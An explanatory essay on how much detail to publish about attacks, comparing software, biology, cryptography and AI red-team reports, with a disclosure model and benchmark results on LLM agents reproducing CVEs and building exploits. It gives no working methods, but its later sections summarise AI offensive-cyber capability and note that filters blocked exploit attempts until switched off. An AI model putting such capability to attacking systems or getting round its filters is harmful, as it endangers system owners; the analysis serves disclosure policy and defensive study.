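# Publishing attack knowledge without the working method in software security, biology, cryptography and AI red-team reports

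## Levels of detail in a published attack

Partial disclosure means publishing that an attack exists and what it affects, but leaving out what a reader would need to carry it out. Security researchers do this with software flaws. Biologists have occasionally done it with dangerous experiments, and cryptographers with a break in a widely used scheme. AI companies do it in red-team reports, which describe deliberate attempts to make a model cause harm or to defeat its safeguards. In full disclosure, the publisher releases everything, including the method or working code. Either can follow coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed time or once a fix is out.

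Publishers vary widely in how much detail they leave out. In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in a door controller, the small networked box that unlocks an office door when someone presents a badge. The researcher could publish at any of six levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

1. Existence: a widely used door controller has a serious flaw.
2. Product: the flaw is in the Corvin D4, software versions 3.0 to 3.6.
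3. Effect: anyone on the building's network can open any door without a badge, and the log shows nothing.
4. General cause: the controller does not properly check who sent a command.
5. Method: the steps, in order, with enough detail for a competent engineer to repeat them.
6. Working tool: a program that opens the door for whoever runs it, whether or not they understand why it works.

A building manager needs level two to find out whether their building is affected, and level three to decide how fast to act. Level four mostly helps rival manufacturers, who can look for the same mistake in their own products. With level five or six, a tester can confirm that a repair works instead of relying on the manufacturer's word. Burglars can read the same report, and level six lets them carry out the attack without any skill. Partial disclosure stops at level four or below, but the boundary between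 four and five is unclear, because an engineer who has spent years on door controllers may be able to work out most of the method from one sentence about the cause.

### Where each field usually stops

When a software vendor learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and publishes an advisory, a public notice about the vulnerability and its fix. The flaw also gets a CVE record, which is an identifier and short description in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. These documents usually cover levels two to four. A proof of concept (PoC), which is code or steps showing that someone can exploit the vulnerability, goes further. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no available fix, while an n-day is a public vulnerability with a fix that some owners have not yet installed. Defenders also share indicators of compromise, traces such as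 a file hash or a network address that let them recognise an attack. A publisher can release these without revealing the method.

Most software flaws seem to stay at level four. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) matched 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases against the 234,982 CVE records that existed in July 2024 and found a PoC for 21.1% of the records. The true share is probably higher, because fewer than a fifth of the PoC reports carried a CVE identifier and some older databases had shut down. On the older of two standard severity scales, 30% of high-severity flaws had a PoC, compared with 11% of low-severity ones.

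Even a public PoC often falls short of level five. Only 58% of the reports gave the steps that trigger the flaw. Dang and colleagues had security researchers try to reproduce 150 sampled vulnerabilities from the reports alone, and the researchers succeeded with 42. The number rose to 118 after they filled the gaps from other sources and their own knowledge. So a good deal of software detail is missing through carelessness rather than a decision to withhold it, and skilled people can often supply it.

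Biologists, by contrast, publish at level five by default. A paper normally includes its methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work, and funders increasingly require researchers to release their data, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) pointed out. A biologist who wants to publish at a lower level has to ask for an exception. The question of whether to withhold detail comes up with dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or harm. Much of biology fits that description, so US policy singles out a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", which covers work in the life sciences whose results someone could foreseeably turn to serious harm with little or no modification. For the riskiest projects that still go ahead, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues,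 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposed limits on publishing methods or data.

A biology paper can also contain the full method (level five) but no discussion of its use as a weapon (level three). Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, described how scientists published the methods for synthesizing horsepox in the laboratory and journalists then spelled out the implications.

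Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break or weaken cryptographic schemes, is also usually published at level five, because other cryptanalysts can rarely judge a claimed break without seeing the argument. AI red-team reports tend to stop at level three or four. They describe the kind of harm, how often testers elicited it and perhaps the type of technique, but leave out the wording that worked.

Habit explains some of these differences. Four practical conditions probably explain more:

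| Field | Is there a fix? | How long does it take to spread? | What skill does an attacker need? | Who must know in order to defend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Usually a patch, at or soon after publication | Days to years, as each owner installs it | Little with a working tool, a lot without one | Everyone who runs the product |
| Biology | Often none until someone develops a drug or vaccine | Years | A lot, much of it learned only at the bench | Mainly health agencies and specialist laboratories |
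| Cryptography | Usually a replacement scheme | Years, where the scheme sits inside devices and standards | A lot to find the attack, less to run it, sometimes with heavy computing | Everyone who relies on the scheme |
| AI models | Often partial: retraining or filtering | Days on the developer's own servers; copies already downloaded may never get it | Often little, since many attacks consist of text | The developer, and others whose models share the weakness |

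The last column matters because the detail defenders need varies by field. Millions of people may have to act on a software flaw, but most of them only have to install a patch, and level two or three gives them enough detail to do that. A new pathogen may have no existing remedy, so a few laboratories have to invent one, and they may need everything the discoverer has. It is much easier to send the full version privately to twenty laboratories than to a million system administrators.

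### The case for publishing

The argument over discussing attacks in public is older than computers. In July 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs, in London for the Great Exhibition, opened a strong-room lock by the respected firm of Chubb in 25 minutes, before eleven witnesses. He then took sixteen days to pick a padlock that another firm, Bramah, had long displayed in its shop window with an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could open it. Newspapers argued over whether the trials were fair, and other people asked whether anyone should discuss lock-picking in public.

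Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, replied in 1853 that secrecy protected nobody. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and knew far more about lock-picking than any book could teach them. Secrecy only left owners trusting bad locks. They compared this to a recent scare over adulterated milk, in which the exposure taught milkmen nothing but taught buyers to be careful. They also argued that publicity would push makers to improve, though Hobbs had new locks of his own to promote. To some extent it did, since Chubb changed its design once the picking method was public. This helped people who bought a new lock, but those with an old one had to replace it or live with the risk.

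Price, a contemporary writer on safes, gave a less flattering account of the same events in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*. He wrote that the method had been in the Encyclopaedia Britannica for nearly twenty years, but that luckily very few people knew it until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England who had "the requisite tools and fingers". If Price was right, the rogues had not been so well informed after all, and the damage came from publicizing a method that was already in print. His remark about fingers also implies that level five is only useful to someone with the skill to follow it.

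Thirty years later, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. "The system" here means the tables, codebooks and devices; the key, which the correspondents can change, stays secret. An army that depends on a secret codebook can trust it only to a few commanders, because if many officers carry copies, one may be lost in any skirmish. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security must lie in the choice of keys only.

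This principle is a rule for designing systems, although people often cite it in favour of full disclosure. Under it, the maker of the door controller should not rely on burglars' ignorance. It doesn't cover what the discoverer of a flaw should publish once ten thousand flawed controllers are installed, since they can't be replaced as easily as a key. Kerckhoffs addressed publication in the same article, which contained a new way of breaking some of the most widely used ciphers. Kerckhoffs denied that exposing their weakness was the act of a bad citizen, because France's enemies could easily have found and used it themselves.

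Kerckhoffs also answered an argument similar to the modern case for partial disclosure. Some authorities held that a field cipher had to resist attack for only three or four hours, because the orders it carried would be out of date by then. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has worked out the key can immediately read every further message sent with it. The second point applies directly to software, where one person who rebuilds a missing tool can share it with everyone else.

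Computer security had a similar dispute around 1990. Members of Zardoz, a closed mailing list for security specialists, would sometimes only hint at a new bug, according to Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. Scott Chasin founded the open list Bugtraq in 1993 on the opposite principle. Its charter, which Chasin (1994) restated for some 2,000 members in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, called for detailed discussion of security holes, "how to exploit, and what to do to fix them". In the posting guidelines in *From the moderator*, Chasin (1995) welcomed exploit programs alongside patches and warnings. Some of this openness came from distrust of vendors. One member suggested on the list that vendors liked secrecy because they did not really support their systems, and would rather that only they and hard-core burglars knew the exploits. Walmsley (1994), in *Re: full disclosure*, replied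 that many more people already knew them. Publishing also helped the hackers of the 1990s establish themselves as employable experts, as Goerzen and Coleman describe in *Wearing Many Hats*.

Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, set out the movement's case most fully. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, the company that by then ran Bugtraq, and used "full disclosure" more loosely than people do now. The term covered anything that gave users enough information to judge their own risk, with or without an exploit, even if the vendor was told first. Rauch objected to quiet reporting because the honest finder of a flaw is often not the first, and because exploits had repeatedly surfaced between the report and the patch. Rauch conceded that full disclosure also gave dangerous code to careless people.

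Rauch's evidence only weakly supports the argument. One example was a flaw in Microsoft's web server that left millions of machines vulnerable. Relatively few were attacked after publication, but Rauch admitted that nobody knows how many would have been attacked without publication. Rauch also said that open discussion had reduced new exploits of buffer overflows, a common programming error, to very few, but this did not last. A quarter of a century later, Dang and colleagues found that buffer overflows were still on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness.

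### The case for caution

The vocabulary on the other side comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of Bostrom's subtypes fit the six levels quite well. A data hazard lies in specifics such as a blueprint, which belong at levels five and six. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without specifics, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to learn that the thing is possible, which is level one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public, as Price thought Hobbs had done. Suppressing an idea can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is worth having.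 Bostrom catalogued harms but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

Biology has some uncomfortable examples of what can follow from publishing even a little detail. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American concern about bioterrorism suggested the idea. Atanda and colleagues emphasised the published research the group drew on, and added that its plans for large-scale release were never realised. The two accounts are compatible, because a warning can give a group the motive and the open literature can give it a starting point while a working weapon is still a long way off.

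Lewis and colleagues advised disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They did not ask for general secrecy, which they thought could backfire by keeping information from people who might build countermeasures. As an example, they cited a newly reported botulinum toxin whose discoverers had withheld its genetic sequence. The best way to disclose depends on who the bad actors are. If they are few and highly capable, they probably already know an easily found fact or will soon find it, so publishing it does little harm. If they are many and unskilled, most of them might never reach even an easy insight alone, and publishing it would make it available to them all. Lewis and colleagues added that the part that is hardest to work out is the most dangerous to reveal, and that this part may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists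 seldom write down.

Hobbs and Rauch pictured an expert attacker who was already ahead of the public, while the biologists' caution makes most sense against a crowd of amateurs. Both kinds of attacker exist in every field. In software, an expert can turn a method into a tool that amateurs can use without skill. Laboratory skill is much harder to pass on, so leaving out a step may hold amateurs back for longer in biology than in software.

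Two lengths of time therefore matter when deciding how much detail to publish. Rebuild time is how long someone takes to work out the part of an attack that the publisher left out. Defender delay is the extra time defenders need to respond because that part is missing. The decision depends on whether leaving out the method slows attackers more than it slows defenders, but Hobbs, Kerckhoffs and the founders of Bugtraq measured neither time.

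## Deciding whether holding back detail can help

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a famous slogan from the Second World War has it that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain how both camps could be right about their own work. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, separated two effects of disclosure. It can tip off attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It can also help defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. If each effect is either small or large, there are four cases:

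| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: facts anyone can already look up | Open source: flaws in a program whose code outsiders can read and improve |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: where the booby traps are around a base | Information sharing: intelligence that the FBI passes to the CIA |

Full disclosure suits the open-source case, and secrecy suits the military one. In the public-domain case, the choice hardly matters. Information sharing is the hard case because disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Partial disclosure is one way to give defenders most of the help without giving attackers all of it.

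The same flaw can fall into different cases depending on how much the publisher reveals. In an email that Farber (2004) circulated as *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, David Byrden criticised the assumption that disclosure covers every detail. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms but not their keys. For the door controller, the product name and affected versions belong in the open-source case. A working tool belongs in the military case, or in the information-sharing case if managers use it to test a repair.

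Swire (2001) explained the difference between computers and army bases by how closely each attack resembles a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the others see this and walk round. How long the trick lasts depends on how often people attack, how much they learn each time and how easily they can tell each other. The defender can surprise attackers again by digging new pits overnight. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because intruders can walk past it many times without learning it is there.

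Mass-market software is close to the worst case for secrecy. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them traps that freeze it permanently. Few people would attack a fort at those odds, but a hacker with enough copies of the program can try all twelve and post the one that works online.

A withheld method is a similar kind of secret, so this reasoning suggests that it won't stay secret for long in software. But Swire also interviewed network security experts, who suggested that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed scripts they didn't understand, and got stuck if one step failed. The security expert Richard Smith therefore described flaws abstractly, so that professionals could still understand the problem but most hackers had no script to follow. Interviews are weak evidence, and Swire called for proper measurements. A later comparison,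 *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure.

Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, admired the model but doubted that anyone could easily estimate how much attackers learn. A publisher who guesses too low will make bad decisions, believing "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate.

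Holding back detail may not protect a program, partly because the defender can't watch attackers study it. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, pointed out that people who look for flaws in a program usually control the copy they are studying, so they can run it as often as they like. *Security by Obscurity*, a comment on Swire's paper from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, says that a cryptographer can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key, but nobody can predict how hard it will be to guess a secret algorithm. A withheld method is more like the algorithm, so it is hard to predict how much protection withholding it gives.

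The questions in Swire's model are still the right ones, but the answers will often be guesses, and the person guessing may have an interest in the result. Swire (2006) observed in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that organisations disclose or hide information for competitive reasons as well as for security. A vendor that would rather keep a flaw quiet can easily persuade itself that attackers will be slow.

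### Why software may be a special case

Swire wrote about computer security, and AI researchers later borrowed many of that field's conclusions when debating whether to publish their own work. Shevlane and Dafoe (*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, 2020) asked whether those conclusions hold outside software.

They considered whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers who couldn't make the discovery themselves but can use it once they have read it. For defenders, they considered how many more people would look for a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

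Software does well on most of these factors. Attackers can take the product apart themselves, so some of them learn nothing new from publication. Many programmers can fix an ordinary bug, and the vendor can send out the patch over the internet. Other research may do much worse. A program that imitates voices, for example, exploits people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosure often favours the defence in software, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own publications.

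The advantage varies even within software. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to work out when full public disclosure benefits society, and found that it does more good if users can develop fixes themselves without too much effort. In *Network Security Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal pointed out that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure helps hackers reverse-engineer the flaw. Publishing a flaw in an old door controller that nobody updates may therefore be more like publishing details of a biological hazard than publishing a flaw in a web browser.

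In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the value of withholding detail depends on whether the people who would misuse the work could have reproduced it themselves. A common objection is that withholding is futile because someone else will soon repeat the work. In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first released only smaller versions, citing the risk of misuse. Other researchers trained and released a similar model before OpenAI released the full one. However, a replication by skilled researchers doesn't show that a spammer could have rebuilt the model.

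The reply holds as long as the researchers keep their copy private. Once they release it, the spammer only has to download it. A publisher therefore also needs to ask whether anyone who can rebuild the missing part is likely to publish it.

### Counting the days

Both accounts describe a race between attackers and defenders, and simple arithmetic shows which side gains when the method is withheld. Let F be the time defenders need to fix a flaw after full disclosure, H the defender delay, and R the rebuild time, all in days.

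Under full disclosure, attackers can start on the day of publication and defenders finish on day F, so the exposure lasts F days. Under partial disclosure, defenders finish H days later, but attackers can't start until day R. The exposure then lasts F + H − R days, or zero if R is larger than F + H.

The difference between the two is R − H days. As long as some exposure remains, withholding helps only if R is greater than H, however large F is. If R is 10 and H is 3, withholding saves a week whether owners take 30 days or 300 to fix their door controllers, although a week is a small part of 300 days.

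Attackers differ in skill, so they don't all have the same R. Suppose that 100 burglars want to attack the door controller, that F is 30, and that H is 3 because managers take longer to check the repair without the method. An attacker-day is one day on which one burglar can attack. Full disclosure gives 100 × 30 = 3,000 attacker-days.

Now suppose the publisher leaves out the method. Five expert burglars rebuild it in 1 day, and the other 95 take 30 days. Each expert can attack for 30 + 3 − 1 = 32 days and each of the others for 30 + 3 − 30 = 3 days. The total is 160 + 285 = 445 attacker-days, about 85% less than under full disclosure. But if one of the experts posts the method online on day 2, the other 95 have 31 days each, and the total is slightly worse than if the publisher had released everything:

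| What happens | Days for each of 5 experts | Days for each of 95 others | Total attacker-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Partial disclosure, nobody republishes | 32 | 3 | 445 |
| Partial disclosure, republished on day 10 | 32 | 23 | 2,345 |
| Partial disclosure, republished on day 2 | 32 | 31 | 3,105 |

The rule that R must exceed H also holds for a group of attackers if R is their average rebuild time and every attacker has some exposure. In the example, the average is 28.55 days, far above H. Republication on day 2 lowers it to 1.95 days, below H. If the expert republishes on day 4 or later, partial disclosure is again the better choice.

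Experts who rebuild the method quickly weaken the case for withholding it surprisingly little if they keep it to themselves. With these numbers, partial disclosure would still be slightly better even if 93 of the 100 burglars could rebuild the method in a day. Experts may do more damage per day than amateurs, but each of the five would have to do more than 256 times as much before their two extra days cancelled out the gain. That is conceivable if the experts are a professional gang and the others are teenagers.

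All of this depends on invented values of R and H. Real values have to come from cases where someone timed the rebuilding or measured what defenders lost.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some attackers may have had the method before anyone published anything. Rauch suspected this was common. Their R is zero, so withholding only gives them H more days. They would be easy to add to the calculation if anyone knew how many there were.

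The example also fixes the number of burglars at 100, although an announcement may attract more. Full and partial disclosure both draw attention, so this is mainly a reason to say nothing until a fix is ready. But partial disclosure may attract different people. Secrets have a special allure, as Bostrom put it, and an obvious gap in a report could tempt skilled people to fill it. In that case, withholding the detail would shorten R.

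Attacker-days also don't measure how much harm an attack would do. Ten fewer attacker-days against the door controller might prevent a burglary or two. For a dangerous pathogen, suppose that each attacker-day carries a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people. Each attacker-day then causes ten deaths on average, so removing ten attacker-days saves an average of a hundred lives. That can justify considerable inconvenience to scientists who want to read the method, even if R is only slightly longer than H. A short delay may also prevent the attack, if the few people who would attempt it lose interest or get arrested in the meantime.

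However, severity doesn't change which side gains time. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that greater potential harm magnifies the effects of publication in both directions. If leaving out the method delays a vaccine longer than it delays attackers, withholding does more harm than good, and the net harm grows with the severity of the threat. Severity can therefore justify withholding for a small net delay to attackers, but not when the net delay falls on defenders.

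If a flaw can never be fixed, F has no end. Withholding the method can't delay a repair, so H is effectively zero and even a rebuild time of a few days is a gain. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of problems that are hard or impossible to fix include nuclear weapons and master-key locks, where the remedy may be to replace the locks. Swire argued similarly in a 2001 draft that when defenders have already patched everything they can, publicizing the remaining flaw shows more people how to exploit it without suggesting any improvement. Swire's example was periods in the history of cryptography when the best codebreakers could read anything that the best codemakers wrote.

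A publisher can easily be wrong about whether a weakness is permanent. Swire allowed that exposing such a weakness might slightly raise the chance of a fundamental breakthrough in defence, though it would also lead to extra attacks in the meantime. Even where a repair is impossible, defenders may be able to take other precautions, such as posting a guard at a door with a bad lock. If they need the method to choose those precautions well, H is no longer zero, and the publisher has to compare it with R again.

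## Rebuilding a missing software exploit from the description

Rebuild time is easier to measure in software than in most fields. Researchers can take an old flaw, hide part of what is known about it, and time how long someone takes to work out the missing part. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an exercise in which 43 security experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws, or about ten hours per flaw. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) took between 5 and 24 hours to reproduce each of 40 web application flaws, even though they could consult a published proof of concept when there was one.

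Researchers automated some of this work long before modern AI. In 2008, David Brumley and three colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a tool could compare a program before and after a security update and generate an exploit for the flaw the update fixed. The tool worked on five Microsoft programs. The researchers warned that if a vendor releases an update gradually, the first people to receive it can attack those still waiting.

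Large language models made the work easier and more general. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 ran as an agent that could issue commands, read the results and try again. It exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had the CVE description, but only one without it. Every other model in the test failed on all 15. Later papers, such as *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), often cite the first result as "87%", which sounds more solid than a result from only 15 flaws.

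The 15 flaws were probably fairly easy. Zhu and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-4o, on their 40 web flaws, all rated critical. In the "one-day" setting, the agents had the public description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, they had only the application and a list of goals, such as logging in as the administrator. With five tries at each flaw, the best agents succeeded on 25% with the description and 13% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) One agent did better without the description because it could look for an easier attack than the one described.

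### Crashes, working exploits and defended systems

Success means different things in these tests. Suppose someone finds that a malformed message makes the door controller freeze. That proves the flaw is real, but it doesn't open the door. Opening it takes a working exploit, which in a real building may also have to get past protective features that the manufacturer has switched on. A claim that AI can "reproduce" half of all known flaws might refer to any of these three results.

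The work needed to turn a reproduced flaw into a break-in depends on the kind of flaw. A program that mishandles its memory is often easy to crash but very hard to take over. In a web application, reproducing the flaw may already be the attack, as when a stranger can delete a customer's records by sending one request.

Shaikh therefore graded results on a four-step scale: no evidence, flaw triggered, flaw exploited with real impact, and full compromise. Shaikh's system at least triggered 409 of 603 flaws (68%), at $1.50 each. Its job was easier than a real attacker's, though, because it attacked small applications that it had built around the vulnerable component and designed to be exploitable, instead of the original products.

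### From a description to a crash

The best evidence on how much each piece of information helps comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*. They collected 1,507 old memory flaws from 188 open-source projects and asked agents to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The agents always had the program's source code. Wang and colleagues then varied what else they had, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

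| Information besides the source code | Flaws reproduced |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.5% |
| A short description | 9.4% |
| The description and the place where the program crashed | 13.1% |
| All of that, plus the patch and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The description made the largest difference, although its median length was only 24 words. Wang and colleagues dropped flaws whose descriptions didn't give a rough location and cause, so the remaining descriptions belong at level four of the six levels of detail. Many advisories are vaguer, and the test can't show how well an agent would do given only the product and the flaw's effect.

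GPT-4.1 is now an old model. When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best single model reproduced 17.9% of the flaws from their descriptions. The security company depthfirst reports in its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. The company considers the test exhausted, partly because some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test.

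Most developers publish results only for the version with the description, so it's unclear how much a patch would help the newest models, though it can't add much to a score above 90%. So if the source code is public, about two dozen words on the location and cause are usually enough for the best agents to reproduce the crash.

CyberGym covers only memory flaws. Ullah and colleagues tested their system, CVE-GENIE, on a much wider range of flaws, using 841 CVE records published between June 2024 and May 2025. CVE-GENIE gathers the public information about a flaw, installs the vulnerable version of the product, writes an exploit and then writes a program to check that the exploit worked. With OpenAI models from early 2025, it reproduced 428 of the flaws (51%). By the researchers' count, 231 of those 428 had no public proof-of-concept exploit.

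A PoC helped with some kinds of flaw but not others. Among flaws that exposed private information, CVE-GENIE reproduced 15 of the 20 with a PoC and 5 of the 23 without one. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in another visitor's browser, it reproduced 46% with or without a PoC. Cross-site scripting was the most common kind of flaw in the sample, and it is so familiar that the agents probably knew what an exploit looked like.

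Many of the failures had more to do with installing an old version of the product, where CVE-GENIE often ran out of time or money, than with missing information about the flaw. It did best with software libraries (73%), which are simple to install, and badly with desktop applications (18%).

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, found similar obstacles. They gave agents the source code and CVE description for 80 web flaws, and the best agent reproduced 22.5% in three tries. In a separate test on 12 flaws, the best agent triggered 67% when the researchers logged in to the application for it, 50% when they told it to log in by itself, and 8% when they didn't mention logging in.

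This test can help a publisher decide what to leave out, but only up to a point. An advisory may say that an attacker needs an account, but the attacker still has to get one, even after full disclosure. Liu and colleagues also barred the agents from using a web browser, which a real attacker would use.

### What the patch gives away

Fixes to open-source software are public. Anyone can compare the code before and after a fix and see where the mistake was, even if the advisory mentions only the product and the effect. In CyberGym, the median project had 387,491 lines of code and the median patch changed seven lines in one file, so a reader of the patch has very little code left to search.

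A patch may also contain a test that helps someone rebuild the exploit. In one of Ullah and colleagues' cases, the developer had added an automatic test to check that the flaw did not return, and this test closely resembled the PoC in the advisory. When the researchers hid the advisory, CVE-GENIE found the test and rebuilt the exploit in nine minutes for $0.67. When they also hid the patch, leaving only the CVE description, CVE-GENIE needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50.

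Ullah and colleagues repeated this on 15 fairly easy flaws that CVE-GENIE could reliably reproduce with full information, allowing three tries each time. It still reproduced 11 without the advisory or any PoC, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the description. They thought that working PoC code gave the strongest guidance and that the patch was the best substitute, but 15 flaws are too few to tell whether the patch or the advisory matters more.

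Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested the patch by itself. They used 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that people had already exploited for a Google reward programme. They gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patch and the vulnerable code, but no internet access. The agent crashed the kernel in 56 of the 100 cases on the first run, and every success came within 34 minutes. On another set of kernel flaws, the agent took 17 minutes per success, compared with almost 12 hours for a leading conventional tool.

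Developers attach a short message to each patch. The agent reproduced 56 flaws with these messages and 39 without them. Thirteen of the messages did not mention that there was a flaw to trigger, and in those cases the agent reproduced six flaws with the message and six without it. So developers can hinder an agent by writing vaguer messages, but it can still reproduce many flaws from the code alone.

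In Linux, a fix appears first in the main version of the kernel, and other developers then copy it into the versions that run on phones and servers. Pu and colleagues note that this copying often takes dozens of days and occasionally more than half a year. A company that ships one of these versions could leave every detail out of its advisory, but by then attackers would have been able to read the patch for weeks.

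The agent reproduced 64% of ordinary flaws but only 29% of those that depend on two operations happening at almost exactly the same moment. Repeating the test helped a little. Two runs together reproduced 63 of the 100 flaws, a third run on the failures added one, and further runs added none.

Models may have read about some of these flaws during training, but this probably explains only a small part of their success. Pu and colleagues' agent reproduced 59% of the flaws patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ullah and colleagues used only flaws published after their models' training data ended.

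### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested the step after the one tested by CyberGym and the Linux test. It gave agents a description of each flaw and an input that already triggered it, and asked them to turn that input into an exploit that ran code without permission. The 898 flaws came from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%).

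The researchers had switched off several standard protective features for this test. When they switched these features on and retried the successful cases, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The older GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to 3, and the four weaker models, which had produced at most 15 exploits each, fell to zero. AI of the same generation could reproduce more than 80% of the crashes in CyberGym but exploit about 5% of the ExploitGym flaws with standard protections on. This comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws are different, but the gap is large.

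These numbers are probably too low for a patient attacker. Each agent had one attempt, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. The test also dates from May 2026, and newer models are likely to do better.

The researchers had an advantage over ordinary customers because they had special access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. Ordinary customers would have to get around these filters or use a model without them, which may be weaker.

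The agents also exploited flaws that the descriptions didn't mention. GPT-5.5 gained control of 210 targets, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one described, often a more useful one nearby. An advisory that names the faulty component can therefore help attackers even if they can't use the described flaw, and withholding the method for exploiting that flaw doesn't prevent this.

### What withholding is still worth

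At these prices, cost is unlikely to deter anyone who wants to reproduce a flaw:

| Test | What the agent had | What counted as success | Result | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Description and a running application | One of eight kinds of attack | Up to 25% of 40 | 4 to 22 minutes | $0.70 to $1.70 |
| Ullah and colleagues | Everything public, including source code | Triggering the flaw | 51% of 841 | About 18 minutes per success, in a smaller trial | $2.77 |
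| Liu and colleagues | Description and source code | Triggering the flaw | Up to 22.5% of 80 | 26 to 34 minutes per success | $1.68 to $2.19 per success |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch and source code | A crash | 56% of 100 | 19 minutes | $4.02 |
| Wang and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, with GPT-5.5 | Description, triggering input and source code | Running code without permission, protections off | 13% of 898 | 70 minutes | $34.55 |

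Newer models haven't made this kind of work much more expensive. In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol scored 78% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), at an average of $1.34 and 12 minutes per test. The benchmark tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, which is similar to rebuilding an exploit but not the same task.

Shaikh reports that more than 48,000 CVE records were published in 2025. Running CVE-GENIE on all of them at $2.77 each would cost about $133,000, though it couldn't attempt many of them because the products' source code isn't public. Still, a criminal group or intelligence agency with that budget doesn't have to guess which advisories are worth the effort.

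Partial disclosure depended on a skill gap between experts and amateurs. In the example of the 100 burglars, leaving out the method helped because most of them were slow to rebuild it. If an agent lets all 100 rebuild the method in a day, each has 32 days to attack instead of 30. The total rises from 3,000 attacker-days to 3,200, so the publisher has inconvenienced the building managers without any benefit.

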